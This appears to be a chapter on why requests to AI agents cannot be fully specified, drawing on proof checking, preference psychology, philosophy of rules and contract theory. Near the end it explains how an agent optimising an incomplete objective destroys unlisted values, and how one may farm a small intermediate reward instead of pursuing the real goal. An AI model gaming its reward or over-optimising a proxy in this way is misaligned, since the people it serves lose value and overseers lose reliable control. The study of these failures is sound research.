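The distinction between a valid proof and an acceptable result is much older than coding agents. Smith (1985) made it in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk on accidental nuclear war. In October 1960, the radar at an American early-warning station in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the station indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Smith argued that proving the program correct would probably not have exposed the problem. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they had no reason to put it in the specification.

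Smith complained that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. He wanted to call this "relative consistency". Suppose the specification is, for a given number C, to find A and B such that A × B = C. You enter 14, hoping for 2 and 7, and the program returns 1 and 14. If you rule out 1 as an answer, it can return −1 and −14. You could require both answers to be greater than 1, but then the program has no permitted answer for 7. Each time, somebody has to notice that the result isn't what they meant.

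A specification can be too strict as well as too loose. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag might meet that condition, while a good refrigerator would fail it if somebody switched on a toaster inside.

Smith still thought such proofs useful, because trying to write one forces people to spell out their assumptions and often exposes mistakes. His objection about program size is out of date, because researchers could verify at most a few hundred lines in 1985 and have since verified the core of an operating system. His point about the moon doesn't depend on the length of the program.

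He treated mathematics as a special case. Mathematics is about abstract structures, so the model and the world it describes are nearly the same thing, whereas a program that controls a radar has to deal with the actual sky. This almost eliminates the model gap, and a proof checker closes the evaluation gap, which leaves the requirement gap.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved as stated in the file, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant.

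In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. In a discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to confirm first that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem follow from a known result. Erdős died in 1996 and can't be asked what he meant. Bloom thought he might have miswritten the harder question, but called this pure speculation.

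*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports many such cases. An AI agent attempted 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open, and mathematicians could grade 200 of its promising answers as right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 correctly answered a misread or badly worded version of the problem, and were often trivial.

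The agent wrote these proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean, but a proof checker would not have helped, because the mistake was in the question. Most of the mismatches arose because the agent didn't have the website's definitions of technical terms, which the researchers could have supplied. Problem 75 was harder to fix because the website had accurately copied flawed wording from a paper by Erdős. The researchers learnt of the flaw only after consulting outside experts.

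A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, examines the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

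Whether a formal proof has to match the written one depends on what the reader wants to know. OpenAI has also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company published both a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch would matter to a reader who wants to know whether the paper's argument works. For a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, the formal statement has to match the official problem, but the proof can take any route.

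Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve even the halting problem for every case. Their result is about methods that would work on all texts, so mathematicians can still check one statement carefully.

Some statements are much easier to check than others. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of AI systems on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, rates the risk of a wrong translation as relatively low because these conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could contain an error. As a safeguard, Krentsel and colleagues mention having several systems translate the same conjecture independently, then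 testing whether the results are logically equivalent. This can catch one system's mistake but not a flaw in the original wording, such as Erdős's, because faithful translations would all reproduce it.

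## Wants that are not settled before the work starts

When mathematicians find a badly worded Erdős problem, they can look for the question he had in mind. A user who asks an agent for something may not have anything definite in mind yet. This gives a short argument against complete specification:

1. When the user writes the request, at least one detail of the task is indeterminate: the user cares about it but has no answer yet.
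2. Nobody can record an answer that doesn't exist.
3. So the request is incomplete, however carefully the user writes it.

The argument rejects Peng's assumption that an intent exists before the user expresses it. The logic is sound, since users can't write down an answer they don't have. The argument still needs evidence that people make requests with details they haven't settled, and for which tasks.

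Telling the agent "you decide" doesn't avoid the problem. A user who orders a logo "in any colour" may still hate it in orange, because letting the agent choose doesn't guarantee that the user will like every choice. If the user would accept any colour, that detail was underconstrained all along and the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Plans with parts left open

Sensible planners leave parts of their plans open. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but hasn't decided which route to take or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Working out every detail takes time, and the world may change in the meantime, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. Open details also leave room for other plans, whereas someone who has already decided to pay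 for the book in cash can't spend all her cash at lunch.

Most requests will probably leave some details open, but that doesn't mean the user's wants about those details are unsettled. She may not care which card she uses, for example, in which case an agent can pick either.

Bratman gives a more relevant example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but hasn't settled how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would clash with his plan to meet an old friend, which leaves a cab or a bus. He cares about speed, convenience and cost, so he isn't indifferent between the two, but he hasn't yet weighed these considerations against each other. Experiments on how people form preferences make it harder to believe that his wishes already determine the answer and he only has to work it out.

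### Preferences that depend on how somebody asks

One of these experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes how he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered players pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
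| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 for the safer one and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 for the riskier one. Players first chose which bet they would rather play, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put the higher price on the riskier bet about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

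Although the bets have the same average value, the players don't seem to have been answering at random out of indifference. Random prices would have split the people who chose the safer bet roughly in half. Slovic's explanation is that people use the information differently in the two tasks. They mostly look at the odds when choosing, but when setting a price they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough. A later experiment supported this. It replaced the money with prizes that are harder to convert into a price, such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

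The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, including that psychologists had run it, and designed their own experiments to address them. The reversals persisted even when they paid people for good decisions and let them say they were indifferent.

Suppose an agent used one form to ask these players which bet they wanted and another to ask what each bet was worth to them. About half of the players chose the safer bet, and 87% of those put a higher value on the other one, so the two forms would conflict for more than four players in ten. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering the question, especially when the choice is complex or unfamiliar. But more than half of the players gave consistent answers, so a form might have worked well enough for them.

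### Wants that change as the work takes shape

Building something can also change what people want from it. Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that developers cannot finish the specification before they start on the program. Some software engineers at the time held that they should.

The available technology can force a change to the specification. Suppose the specification calls for a stack, a pile of items from which the program always takes the newest. If the developers build it as an array, with a fixed number of slots, the stack can hold only that many items, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Technology can also suggest additions. Developers who need a search command for a text editor may find that an existing routine also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and decide to offer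 those to users.

The wild cards are better evidence for the argument because the wish for them arose from the work, whereas a limit on the stack compromises on something the developers may have wanted all along. Even so, as with the company and its large refunds, the developers might have answered at once if somebody had asked them about wild cards at the start.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people change their minds in sessions of about an hour. Nine practitioners who worked with language models used a tool to write automatic checks on a model's output. The model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants marked its answers as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their marks.

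In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants wanted to change their criteria for a model's answers as they judged them. Two first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require this of only most items. Five wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad answer. Another, who couldn't decide what to do about hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that it's impossible to determine the criteria completely before people have judged some outputs.

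A study of nine people can't establish that much. Most of them were also working on a task the researchers had picked, so they had little reason to hold settled views about proper nouns in tweets. Someone who had done the job for years might have listed every criterion at the start. Participants may also have added criteria that they would have agreed to straight away if somebody had mentioned them.

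The change to the proper noun rule is harder to explain this way. The two participants had stated a rule that already covered the outputs, then no longer wanted it. They may have relaxed it because they had learnt what the model could do, much as developers might accept a limit on the stack. Whatever the reason, a complete record of what they wanted at the start would have been out of date by the end of the session.

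### How interactive systems deal with open details

Ram and colleagues studied which kinds of open detail designers expect. They searched eleven human-computer interaction conferences and journals for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026, and found 1,352. Two of the researchers cut these to 193 by reading the abstracts and then the full texts. They added five papers they already knew of. Both researchers independently coded the same 50 of the 198 papers, resolved their disagreements and divided up the rest.

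The review doesn't give a figure for each kind of detail. It reports only that indeterminate and underconstrained details together account for "a large part" of the papers, and concludes that the field mostly deals with intent that isn't yet specific enough to act on. This is partly because the review included systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and excluded those for monitoring or operational control. It therefore offers little evidence about how often a person buying tickets is undecided. The review also coded what each design assumes about its users, because a paper describing a system can't show what its users had in mind. Most users of a tool designed for undecided people may know exactly what they want.

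The review is more informative about what systems do with each kind of detail:

| Kind of open detail | What systems do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Fill in a default that the user can change, or turn the open details into controls | A tool for building 3D soundscapes picks the volume and position of a new sound |
| Underexpressed | Suggest an interpretation for the user to correct, offer a short list, ask for an example, or ask narrowing questions | A tool that automates web tasks asks for confirmation when it is unsure which action the user meant |
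| Indeterminate | Ask open-ended questions, or generate candidates and build on the ones the user picks | A drawing canvas generates images from a designer's sketches, and the designer's picks shape the next round |

A short list can fail a user who has already decided. One system offers teachers four sample dialogues for a lesson, and a teacher who wants a different kind can't add it. Lists also influence users who haven't decided. Ram and colleagues warn that people may later remember a system's suggestion as their own idea, and few of the systems record who contributed what.

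Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one, so they would treat a user who says "maybe blue" the same as one who says "it has to be blue". Systems also tend to show people something and wait for a reaction, even when those people know what they want and could just say so. Ram and colleagues attribute this to how easy it has become to generate candidates.

### Unformed, badly worded or hard to put into words

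An agent that gets a vague request needs to know whether the user already knows what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this isn't what they needed but can't say what is. Over two more exchanges, the request becomes one for a phone call to the client, and then one for a short summary for a meeting.

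Abbaschian's test is whether the manager had a settled intention when making the request. If so, better wording would have conveyed it. The manager had not yet decided what to ask for, so no wording would have worked.

Before the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, one captain radioed that his plane was now at takeoff, meaning that it had started its takeoff run. The controller thought the plane was waiting at the takeoff position. The captain knew what he meant, and a clearer phrase could have conveyed it.

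The test is harder to apply when you don't know what the speaker was thinking. Abbaschian acknowledges that people usually have to infer an unformed intention from later behaviour, such as contradictory explanations. But the manager's behaviour could also mean that they had a definite result in mind all along and couldn't describe it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Ram and colleagues cite a system that lets people set up a camera to watch for something, such as a toddler "getting into mischief." A parent may know exactly what counts as mischief but be unable to list the criteria, so the system accepts examples or annotated pictures instead of a description.

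This problem differs from unformed intent because the parent already has an answer but has not fully expressed it. Examples can record at least part of what words leave out. Covering every case may take a great many examples, but that is a practical difficulty. If the detail were indeterminate, examples could not capture it until the parent had made up their mind.

One way to tell whether the parent has a settled standard is to show them the same clips again in a different order. If they do, their judgements should stay much the same. If they are still working out what they think, their judgements are more likely to depend on which clips they have just seen.

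Real cases can involve both. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, all nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to pick out Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both got the same automatic check, which only looked for the sign. The first participant seemed to have a rule in mind that they had failed to express. But Shankar and colleagues note that this participant could refine the rule only after marking several answers, so it may not have been fully formed before then.

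### Could a specification record how the user would choose?

Someone who believes in complete specification can accept that the user hasn't formed an answer and still argue that her disposition to choose can be recorded. The newcomer to the concert hall would pick a certain seat if you showed her the photographs, and she has that disposition before she sees them, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. If the specification included that disposition, the agent wouldn't have to ask.

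This is the best objection to the argument, but it works only if the disposition consistently favours one option. The casino players were disposed to choose the safer bet but also to put a higher price on the riskier one. A record of both dispositions would describe their behaviour accurately, but an agent couldn't use it to decide which bet to place.

Following both answers could even cost the user money. Suppose a player values the riskier bet at 12 chips and the safer one at 8, but would choose the safer one. Her agent pays 12 chips for the riskier bet, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then sells that for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, although each step followed from one of her answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could take money this way from people who stuck to both answers.

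Different ways of asking people what they prefer can produce very different answers. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic also reports that describing the same options differently shifts people's preferences.

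People's judgments can also depend on the order in which they see the options. One of Shankar's participants twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, and might have marked the answers differently had they come in another order. A record of how someone would choose would therefore have to cover every order in which they might see the options, and somebody would still have to decide which order to use.

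You could instead record what the user would choose under ideal conditions, with every option in view and plenty of time to think, but somebody would have to decide which conditions are ideal. Most users have no view on whether their choices or their prices should count. More thought isn't always better, either. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might switch if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may be reasonable to go in anyway.

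A defender could also say that the players had a true preference all along and that one of the methods distorted it. Market experiments give this some support, since economists finally got rid of the reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The players may have discovered what they really wanted, or the penalties may have taught them to be consistent. Either way, a user placing an order for the first time hasn't been through that process.

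### When tastes have settled

The objection is much stronger for people with experience. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) compares two parents buying a pushchair. The first-time parent notices that some are heavy and some are light, but doesn't know whether to want a stable one or one that is easy to steer. The experienced parent has owned a heavy one and is certain that the next will be light. She already has a disposition that could be recorded, and an agent could use it without asking her.

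Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences settle by having 84 students choose between unpleasant noises, about which few people have existing tastes. The noises differed in loudness, length and how many points the student earned for listening. Each student made 45 choices and then rated all the noises. Among students who had first listened to sample noises without choosing, the share of choices that went to the noise they later rated lower fell from 35% of the early choices to 21% of the last ones. Part of the fall may have come from the last choices being closest in time to the ratings, but it still suggests that practice makes choices more consistent, though not fully.

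The students' confidence in their preferences was a poor guide to how consistent they were. Some students began with easy choices, in which one noise was plainly better, while others faced real trade-offs. The first group expressed stronger preferences afterwards but was no more consistent than the second. An agent therefore can't assume a detail is settled just because the user sounds confident about it.

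A better sign of a settled preference is that the user gives the same answer however you ask. Someone who has bought the same coffee every week for years will probably name it whether you show them a list, ask what they would pay or ask what they usually buy. Their preference may once have depended on what was on the shelf, but it is now settled enough to put in a standing order.

### Which tasks the argument covers

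The argument rules out a complete record only while the user is undecided, and she may make up her mind before the agent starts work. The newcomer to the concert hall could look at photographs taken from different seats the week before the sale, form a preference and add it to her order. This takes more than careful writing, but it settles the detail in advance.

This works because the seats already exist. If you ask an agent to design a logo or draft a speech, the options don't exist until it creates them. Old logos and other people's speeches can help you form some preferences early, but you can't react to a draft that nobody has made. If your preference depends on seeing the draft, a specification written beforehand can't include it. The argument therefore holds for such tasks, and would hold even if writing the specification took no effort and the user expressed every existing wish perfectly.

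The argument from unsettled wants does not apply when a person has already decided every detail they care about. Someone who wants a list of numbers in ascending order has nothing left to decide, and neither does an office manager reordering the usual printer paper. Many jobs combine settled and unsettled details. A couple replacing their kitchen can give an agent the exact width of every cupboard on the first day, but they may not know what colour they want until they have seen a few samples on the wall.

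## Conditions that nobody lists in advance

An office manager who asks an AI agent to reorder the usual printer paper has already decided everything she cares about, but her order can still turn out to be incomplete. The supplier may have gone bankrupt, the website may be a copy run by fraudsters, or the office may have flooded overnight. Her wishes are clear, since she could immediately tell the agent what to do in each case. It is less clear whether she could have put every such case on a finite list beforehand.

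Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that nobody could list every condition in advance. Some mean only that the list would be far too long to write, while others think no list of any length would be enough.

### The boat and the sea monster

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, raised what researchers now call the *qualification problem*:

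1. An action has its usual result only under certain conditions. Turning the key starts a car if there is fuel in the tank and nobody has put a potato in the tailpipe.
2. There are far more of these conditions than anyone thinks of, because most of them nearly always hold.
3. So in practice nobody can list them all beforehand.

McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If you exclude bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects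 that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it.

This argument is about length, and McCarthy admits that one version of the puzzle is fully specified. You can describe each situation with three numbers, such as 331 for three missionaries, three cannibals and one boat on the starting bank. The task is to get from 331 to 000 by permitted steps, which takes eleven crossings. This version includes nothing else, so the dunce cannot add anything. Like the rules for the 8-bit adder, it is complete because somebody decided in advance what counts, which nobody can do for a real river.

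McCarthy's remedy was a rule of reasoning called *circumscription*. You tell the program that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that nothing does unless the facts imply otherwise. If you later add that the boat leaks, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

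The instruction can therefore stay short, but the agent now relies on a guess. In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same work, McCarthy calls such conclusions conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones. Everybody accepts this as a convention in a puzzle, but it may be false on a real riverbank, so a cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan.

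### The unwritten "et cetera"

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought that people who make agreements face a similar problem. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers understood by it on the right. In one example, a husband tells his wife that their son Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. On the right, the student explained that Dana was four, that he and his father were on the way home from nursery school, and that he had always needed lifting to reach the meter before.

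Garfinkel kept asking for more detail until the students gave up and complained that the task was impossible. Each explanation relied on further things the reader had to know, so each one gave the students more to explain. He concluded that every agreement contains an unwritten "et cetera" clause. When something unforeseen happens, the parties reinterpret their agreement in light of it and treat the new reading as what they had meant all along.

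Garfinkel claims more than McCarthy does, because he thinks that writing more can't remove the clause. The exercise is weak evidence for this, since the students may simply have run out of patience. Garfinkel also asked them for everything the speakers understood, and an agent needs much less than that for a task like buying printer paper.

### Words and rules that need a reader

The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Background of Meaning* (1980) that the problem begins with the words themselves:

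1. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake".
2. Somebody who stabs the lawn with a knife, or runs over the cake with a lawnmower, has not done what you asked.
3. So something other than the literal meaning determines what counts as obeying.
4. If you write that down, you add more sentences, and what counts as obeying them depends on something unwritten too.
5. So no text can contain everything it depends on.

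Searle called the unwritten part the Background. He thought it consisted mostly of abilities and habits, which would explain why you can't turn it into a list of beliefs. Listing mowing and slicing as separate meanings of "cut" in a dictionary wouldn't settle which one an order means. Searle's example is a farm that sells strips of turf, where "cut the grass" could be an order to slice it. Writing "mow" would remove that ambiguity, but by premise 4 other assumptions would remain, such as that the agent shouldn't mow at three in the morning. Searle claimed that a complete list is impossible, though he admitted elsewhere that he had no conclusive proof.

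Ludwig Wittgenstein made a more general version of the argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher shows a pupil how to keep adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1,000 and continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him a second rule explaining how to apply the first, but the pupil can misread that too. If every rule needed another to interpret it, nobody could ever follow one.

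Wittgenstein still thought rules were useful. People learn through training and practice to apply a rule without consulting another, and a signpost is good enough if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances. But he thought no rule could determine its own application without such practice.

If Searle and Wittgenstein are right, their arguments apply to questions as well as to forms. If an agent asks what "cut" means, the user's answer is just more words. So these arguments don't favour asking over writing everything down, but they do show that whether an instruction is complete depends on the reader as well as the text. "Cut the grass" may be a complete instruction for an experienced gardener, while a machine that has never encountered a lawn would need much more.

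Wittgenstein also gives an example that supports the case for complete specification. Somebody asks you to show the children a game, and you teach them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can truthfully say they didn't mean that sort of game, even if gambling had never crossed their mind. A person can therefore have a settled intent about cases they have never considered. Such details are underexpressed, and the person has only lacked an occasion to mention them.

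### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the *open texture* of rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why lawmakers can't eliminate it.

People who make rules don't know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring. They also haven't fully settled their aims. They may want peace and quiet in a park, for example, but until somebody arrives with a toy car they haven't decided how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment. Hart thought rules could provide for every case in advance only if the world had a limited number of features and we knew them all. He therefore thought this was impossible for general rules in an open world,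 but he didn't claim the same of closed worlds such as chess. He also thought most ordinary cases were clear.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but nobody would drive it.

Hart's second reason is the problem of unsettled wants again, so only his first applies to a user like the office manager, who knows what she wants. If her aims are settled, she could perhaps state them directly instead of trying to list the events that might affect them. Economists have studied this possibility in detail.

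### Why contracts have gaps, and who fills them

Companies often have a lot of money at stake in their contracts and employ lawyers to anticipate trouble, but the contracts still have gaps. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives as reasons the limits of foresight, the cost of drafting, and the fact that a term may depend on something a court can't verify, such as how hard a supplier tried.

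Companies also leave some gaps in contracts on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that two parties with poor information may prefer to sign a loose contract now and renegotiate when they know more, rather than write a complete one. The parties may also leave out a term that would be easy to write. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may focus on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better with a fixed salary. Adding an accurate, measurable condition to a specification can therefore make the result worse.

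When a contract doesn't cover something, somebody still has to decide what happens. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart illustrates this with a power plant built beside a coal mine. Their contract requires pure coal but doesn't list all of the many possible impurities. Ten years later, the one that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but costs the plant more to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant can't easily buy elsewhere, so the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal.

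Hart and Sanford Grossman called the right to decide such matters the *residual control right*, and argued that owning something means having this right over it. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered the manager to dig cleaner coal. But the manager would have had less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because the new owner could take much of the benefit. Whether it is better for the plant to own the mine therefore depends on the case.

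An AI agent doesn't own the user's money, and we wouldn't expect it to hold out for a better price as the mine does. But the agent is acting when the gap appears, so it decides by default unless the user has kept that decision or agency law gives it to her. Two users with identical lists of conditions can therefore get very different results if one agent has to stop at a gap and the other may use its judgement.

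### Agreeing on the value of events you can't describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that failing to foresee events needn't make the parties to a contract worse off. They start from the idea that people care about an event only because of what it is worth to them. Two firms may be unable to describe the product they will trade in ten years, but they can still agree on how to divide its value. In an example from a VoxEU article, if continuing to work together turns out to be worth 12 to you and 10 to me, we share the 22 in whatever way gives us both the best reasons to invest today. We fill in the physical details when we know them.

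Each side may lie about what the deal is worth, so Maskin and Tirole propose a procedure that makes lying unprofitable. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces what it costs her to supply the cleaner coal, and the higher that figure, the more she is paid. Suppose her true cost is $40 a tonne but she announces $60. The power plant can challenge her by naming $40, and she then has to pay a large fine to a third party. Next, the plant offers to buy at $50, halfway between the two figures.

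If her true cost is $40, she makes $10 a tonne by accepting. Accepting also proves that she lied, because she would lose money at $50 if her cost were $60. The third party then gives the fine to the plant. If her cost were $60, she would refuse, and the plant would have to pay a fine of its own. The plant therefore challenges her only when she is lying, so she does best by telling the truth.

The result depends on several assumptions:

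- The parties can estimate how likely different future payoffs are, even if they can't describe the events behind them.
- When the time comes, each of them knows what the deal is worth to the other.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or at least they dislike risk.
- The best contract can treat two events alike if they are worth the same to the parties. This fails when an outcome matters as evidence of how hard somebody worked.

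*Unforeseen Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002) makes the first assumption more plausible. It models a situation in which people can calculate their expected payoff but can't describe the relevant events in a contract, even approximately.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, responded with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. The model assumes that the parties can always renegotiate. Just before the power plant pays a fine to the third party, the plant and the manager would both be better off splitting the money. But if the manager can get a share, she may refuse the $50 offer even when she has lied, to make the challenge fail, so the procedure no longer keeps her honest. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, considers a case where only one of many possible trades will prove worthwhile. As the number of possible trades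 grows, even the best long-term contract ends up achieving no more than an incomplete one.

Maskin replied that this works only if the parties don't mind risk. If they do mind it, the contract can replace the fine with a coin toss between paying the other side a huge sum and receiving one. The risk is enough to deter a false challenge, but the other side gains nothing from the toss on average, so it isn't rewarded for making an honest challenge fail.

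Hart later said that he wasn't comfortable with the strong assumptions his side needed. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their procedure, he knew of no real contract that used one like it. He concluded that people aren't fully rational and changed his research accordingly. Maskin had conceded in 2002 that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. Maskin and Tirole's theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that every unforeseen event does harm, but it doesn't describe well how people make agreements.

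It also supports complete specification less than it first seems to. The parties agree on a procedure in advance, but they settle the details only after the event, by telling each other what the deal is now worth. A user who is asleep or on a plane can't do that. If she can be reached, the fines are probably unnecessary, because her agent isn't supposed to be bargaining against her and can ask what she wants.

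### When the agent optimises an incomplete list

Leaving out a condition may do little harm if the agent only does a small, ordinary job, but it can do much more if the agent optimizes the listed conditions as far as possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such optimization is bound to end badly.

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent can't increase them all indefinitely. The person can tell the agent about only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and the agent tries to score as high as possible on those.

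Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The designer tells the agent to maximise only A + B, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being:

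| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement (each) | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being (each) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Score the agent maximises (A + B) | 2 | 10 | 14.14 |
| Total value to the designer | 16 | 20 | 14.14 |

The agent's score rises throughout. The total value first rises from 16 to 20, then falls below 16. The designer would have been better off without the agent, even though the agent did exactly what the instruction required.

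The loss stops at 14.14 here because pushing diversity below zero wouldn't free any more resources. The theorem covers cases where the neglected features can keep falling. In those cases, the total value will drop below any level you name, whichever features the person listed and whatever method the agent uses, provided three conditions hold. The agent must keep optimising as far as it can. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or unacceptable. And at least one unlisted feature must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage.

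An agent that buys one box of paper and stops doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply disaster for every incomplete order. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, rather than prove, that the person can't list everything, and then work out the consequences of the omission. A single purchase can still go wrong in a similar way. If the office manager asks only for the lowest price, an agent that searches ten thousand sellers is more likely to find paper that jams the printer than one that searches three.

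Updating the instruction can prevent the loss. In the example, A + B was a good instruction at the start, when revenue and engagement were scarce and a small increase in either reduced diversity only slightly. It became a bad instruction after the midpoint, where all four features were at 5 and no further trade was worth making. A designer who checked regularly could have stopped the agent at 20.

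Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this, in which the person sees the current state at regular intervals and either gives the agent a new list of features or turns it off. If each list contains the features that matter most at that point, the agent is guaranteed to improve things for a while. The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

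They also consider an agent that leaves every unlisted feature as it was. Any gain on the listed features is then a real gain, and with regular updates the agent reaches the best possible state. But it is hard to build an agent that avoids affecting many things nobody has told it about.

Listing every feature isn't enough if the weights are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pursue an intermediate goal only as a step towards a final one. If its reward function gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent may keep collecting that reward and never pursue the final goal. In Peng's test, equal weights worked about as well as carefully chosen ones, but the model was writing a single text and couldn't collect the same small reward repeatedly.

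### What a knowledgeable agent can fill in

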